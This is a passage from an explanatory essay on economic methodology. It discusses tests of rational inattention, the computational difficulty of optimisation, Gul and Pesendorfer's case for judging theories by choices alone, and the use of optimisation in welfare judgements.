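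The regress is a good argument against the idea that people literally calculate how much to think. It does not refute an as-if model, which claims only that people choose as if they had spent their attention well. But economists can't observe the cost of attention, so they might be able to excuse any mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. The as-if claim is worth making only if some choices would contradict it whatever the cost of attention.

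Caplin and Dean proved in 2015 that some choices would contradict optimisation even when the economist can't observe the effort behind them. For example, a student sees a screen of coloured dots that is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly blue. She wins a prize for naming the right colour, and she can look for as long as she likes. The economist doesn't know how much effort she makes or how much she minds making it, but he records her answers over many screens.

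The student must make the best use of whatever she has noticed, a condition Caplin and Dean call "no improving action switches". Suppose she wins $10 for saying "red" correctly and $2 for saying "blue" correctly, and when she says "blue" the screen is blue three times out of four. Saying "blue" on those screens earns her $1.50 on average, while saying "red" would earn her $2.50. The effort of looking can't explain her choice, because she had already looked.

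She must also distribute her attention sensibly between tasks. Suppose a correct answer now earns $2 on some screens and $10 on others, whichever colour it is. She is right 80 per cent of the time when the prize is $2 and 70 per cent when it is $10, so she earns $8.60 on average from one screen of each kind. If she had swapped the ways she looked at the two kinds of screen, she would have earned $9.40 on average. Her total effort would have been the same, so no cost of attention makes her choices optimal. With more than two tasks, rearranging her ways of looking among any of them must not raise her total average earnings. Caplin and Dean call this condition "no improving attention cycles".

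In the example with two prizes, the condition means that people are no less accurate when more money is at stake. Caplin and Dean proved that if choices satisfy both conditions, they are optimal for some cost of attention, much as choices that satisfy GARP always fit some utility function.

The test has limits similar to those of GARP. A student who glances at each screen for two seconds, whatever the prize, can pass it, so passing does not rule out a fixed habit. The test also assumes that looking in a particular way takes the same effort in every task. If the economist could suppose that the student finds screens more tiring just because the prize is $10, her answers could no longer violate the second condition. He also has to know the prizes, the chances and the right answers, and see many choices of the same kind, none of which supermarket records provide.

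### Whether optimising is too hard

Simon had also objected that no one can do the calculations optimisation requires. A shopper who either buys or leaves each of 50 products has more than a million billion possible baskets. For some utility functions, computer scientists know of no practical way to find the best basket when there are many products.

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman proved in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2010) that if a list of purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that is easy to maximise. "Easy" means that the number of calculation steps grows only moderately with the size of the problem and does not depend on how many digits the prices have.

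The function constructed earlier from the bread-and-coffee shopper's two purchases is an example. To maximise it, she only needs to compare points per dollar. When coffee costs $5, the first two bags of coffee give her 1.2 points per dollar, bread gives her 1, and further bags of coffee give her 0.8. She therefore buys two bags of coffee and spends the rest of her money on bread. Her real tastes may be much more complicated, but no one could tell that from her two purchases.

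Consumer theory says only that people's behaviour fits some utility function, so one cannot reject it merely because certain utility functions are hard to maximise. As *Complexity and economics* (2011) explains, those who claim that the theory asks the impossible of people assume that it requires them to maximise a particular, difficult function.

The theorem applies only to purchases that already fit a utility function, and most of the households in the supermarket studies made purchases that did not. It therefore doesn't show that people with complicated tastes manage to satisfy them. A shopper whose real tastes were too hard to maximise might well make inconsistent purchases, and an easy function that fitted a few of them would not help her choose the rest. Passing the test is also no evidence that a shopper solved a hard problem if the same purchases always fit an easy one.

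Camara (2023) argues in *Tractable Choice* that computational limits can still help explain behaviour if economists build them into the theory of choice. People facing many connected decisions often break them into smaller ones, for example by setting separate budgets for food and clothes. Someone with unlimited computing ability would not need to do this, so a theory of limited computing could explain such behaviour.

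### The case for looking only at choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the as-if approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005, published in a book in 2008). They argued that economic theories make predictions about choices but not about what happens in the brain, so evidence about brain activity cannot refute the theories, and economists should judge them by the choices people make.

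A comment published by Econlib (2006) illustrates the best part of Gul and Pesendorfer's argument. If someone claimed that a study of cats had disproved a theorem about prime numbers, we could reject the claim without reading the study. In the same way, a finding that shoppers feel anxious or look at only three shelves does not contradict a theory that makes no predictions about feelings or shelves. If the anxiety or limited search affects what shoppers buy, the effect will show up in their purchases, and economists can test the theory there. The blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) points out that Gul and Pesendorfer still accept that psychology can be useful to economists.

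Their position is strongest when two ways of thinking lead to the same choices in every situation, as with the bread-and-coffee shopper who maximises utility and the one who spends half her money on each. A government that wants to know how a coffee tax would affect sales doesn't need to know which method a shopper uses.

The comment on Econlib also objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics independent of psychology by definition. An economist who studies shopping could reasonably want to know why people shop as they do. Burkhard Schipper argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that ordinary economic theory already has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, and that economists already make meaningful use of other evidence.

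### The case for looking at the process

In *As-if behavioral economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) reject the as-if approach in both traditional and behavioural economics. They object that many behavioural models, which behavioural economists call more realistic, only add parameters to a utility function until it fits the data better. They think prospect theory, for example, is almost certainly wrong as a description of how people think. They want economists to describe the steps people actually go through when they make decisions.

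Whether people optimise or follow a rule might matter even to someone who cares only about their choices. Suppose a woman has $10 to share with a stranger and gives away $5. An economist may conclude that she dislikes having more than the stranger does, and fit a utility function with a parameter for the strength of this dislike. But she may instead be following a rule of giving away half. Now suppose the experimenter triples whatever she gives. The utility function predicts that she gives $2.50, so that both end up with $7.50. Under the rule she still gives $5, which leaves her with $5 and the stranger with $15.

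Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the second experiment settles the matter by observing choices, without anyone asking the woman how she thinks. This is true once the experiment has taken place. But economists often have to forecast the effects of a new tax or pension plan before anyone has made choices under it. Knowing how people decide can then be more useful than more observations of choices made in the old situation.

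Varian had made a similar point twelve years before his papers on nearly optimising behaviour, in *Economic Models* (1978), which he wrote with the philosopher Allan Gibbard. They agree with Friedman that no model is exactly true, and that how accurate it must be depends on its purpose. Assuming that there is no air works well for predicting how fast a heavy ball falls from a roof, but badly for a feather. But Gibbard and Varian disagree that only the accuracy of the predictions matters. Economists often use models to predict what will happen when conditions change, and they have no reason to trust such a prediction unless they think the model's conclusions are roughly right because its assumptions are roughly right.

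Gibbard and Varian thought the assumption of optimising could pass this test even though it is false. If people's mistakes are not systematic, they may cancel out in the total of many people's purchases. They noted an exception, since businesses might find ways to profit from customers' random mistakes.

Mistakes that come from a shared rule do not cancel out. If every bakery in a town sets its prices by adding a margin to full cost, a rise in rents will push up the price of bread, but a model of profit maximisation that holds the number of bakeries fixed will not predict the increase. Whether optimisation is a good approximation therefore depends on both how similar people's mistakes are and how much each mistake costs.

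Halevy and Mayraz apply the same reasoning to utility functions fitted to investors' choices. Afriat's theorem does not guarantee that such a function will predict a person's choices in other problems, even closely related ones. Suppose an investor bought only the cheapest share when prices were far apart, and an economist fitted a utility function to those choices. If she then has to divide her money between a safe asset and a riskier one that pays more on average, the fitted function predicts that she will put everything into the riskier one. Halevy and Mayraz suggest that she might well buy equal quantities of both, following a rule she uses when prices are similar.

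Describing the process does not automatically solve this problem. To predict her choice, an economist would have to know which rule she would apply to the new problem, not just that she follows rules, and psychologists who favour a toolbox of rules have had the same difficulty. Halevy and Mayraz regard their experiment as only the beginning of research into how people pick their rules. Neither approach can reliably predict choices in new situations without evidence that the utility function or rule it has measured stays the same when the situation changes.

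### Whether people are better off

Economists also use optimisation to judge whether people benefit from their choices, and good predictions are not enough for this. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer give the example of a car sale. The buyer would pay at most $5,000, the seller would accept no less than $4,000, and they agree on $4,500. Economists say that each has gained $500, and they add up such gains to argue that free exchange leaves people as well off as possible.

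If prediction is the only standard, as Friedman held, Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer see no reason to prefer rational consumers to Becker's random ones. Both models predict that demand falls as price rises, they argue, and rationality is the more restrictive assumption. But if the most a random buyer will pay for a car is $5,000, that does not show the car is worth that much to her. They conclude that economists who defend rationality by its predictions can still claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are optimal.

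This argument goes too far if demand falls in ways that random choice does not predict, or if individuals are much more consistent than random choosers, as they were in most of the laboratory experiments. Consistency makes it more plausible that a person's choices express what she wants, but does not prove it, because the shopper who looks only at the first aisle may choose consistently for years and never find the muesli she would like best.

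Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the difficulty by using "better off" to mean only what the person would choose. An economist can then check claims about welfare against choices alone. But a consumer who is better off in this sense isn't necessarily happier or healthier, and a reader who doesn't know the definition will probably think she is.
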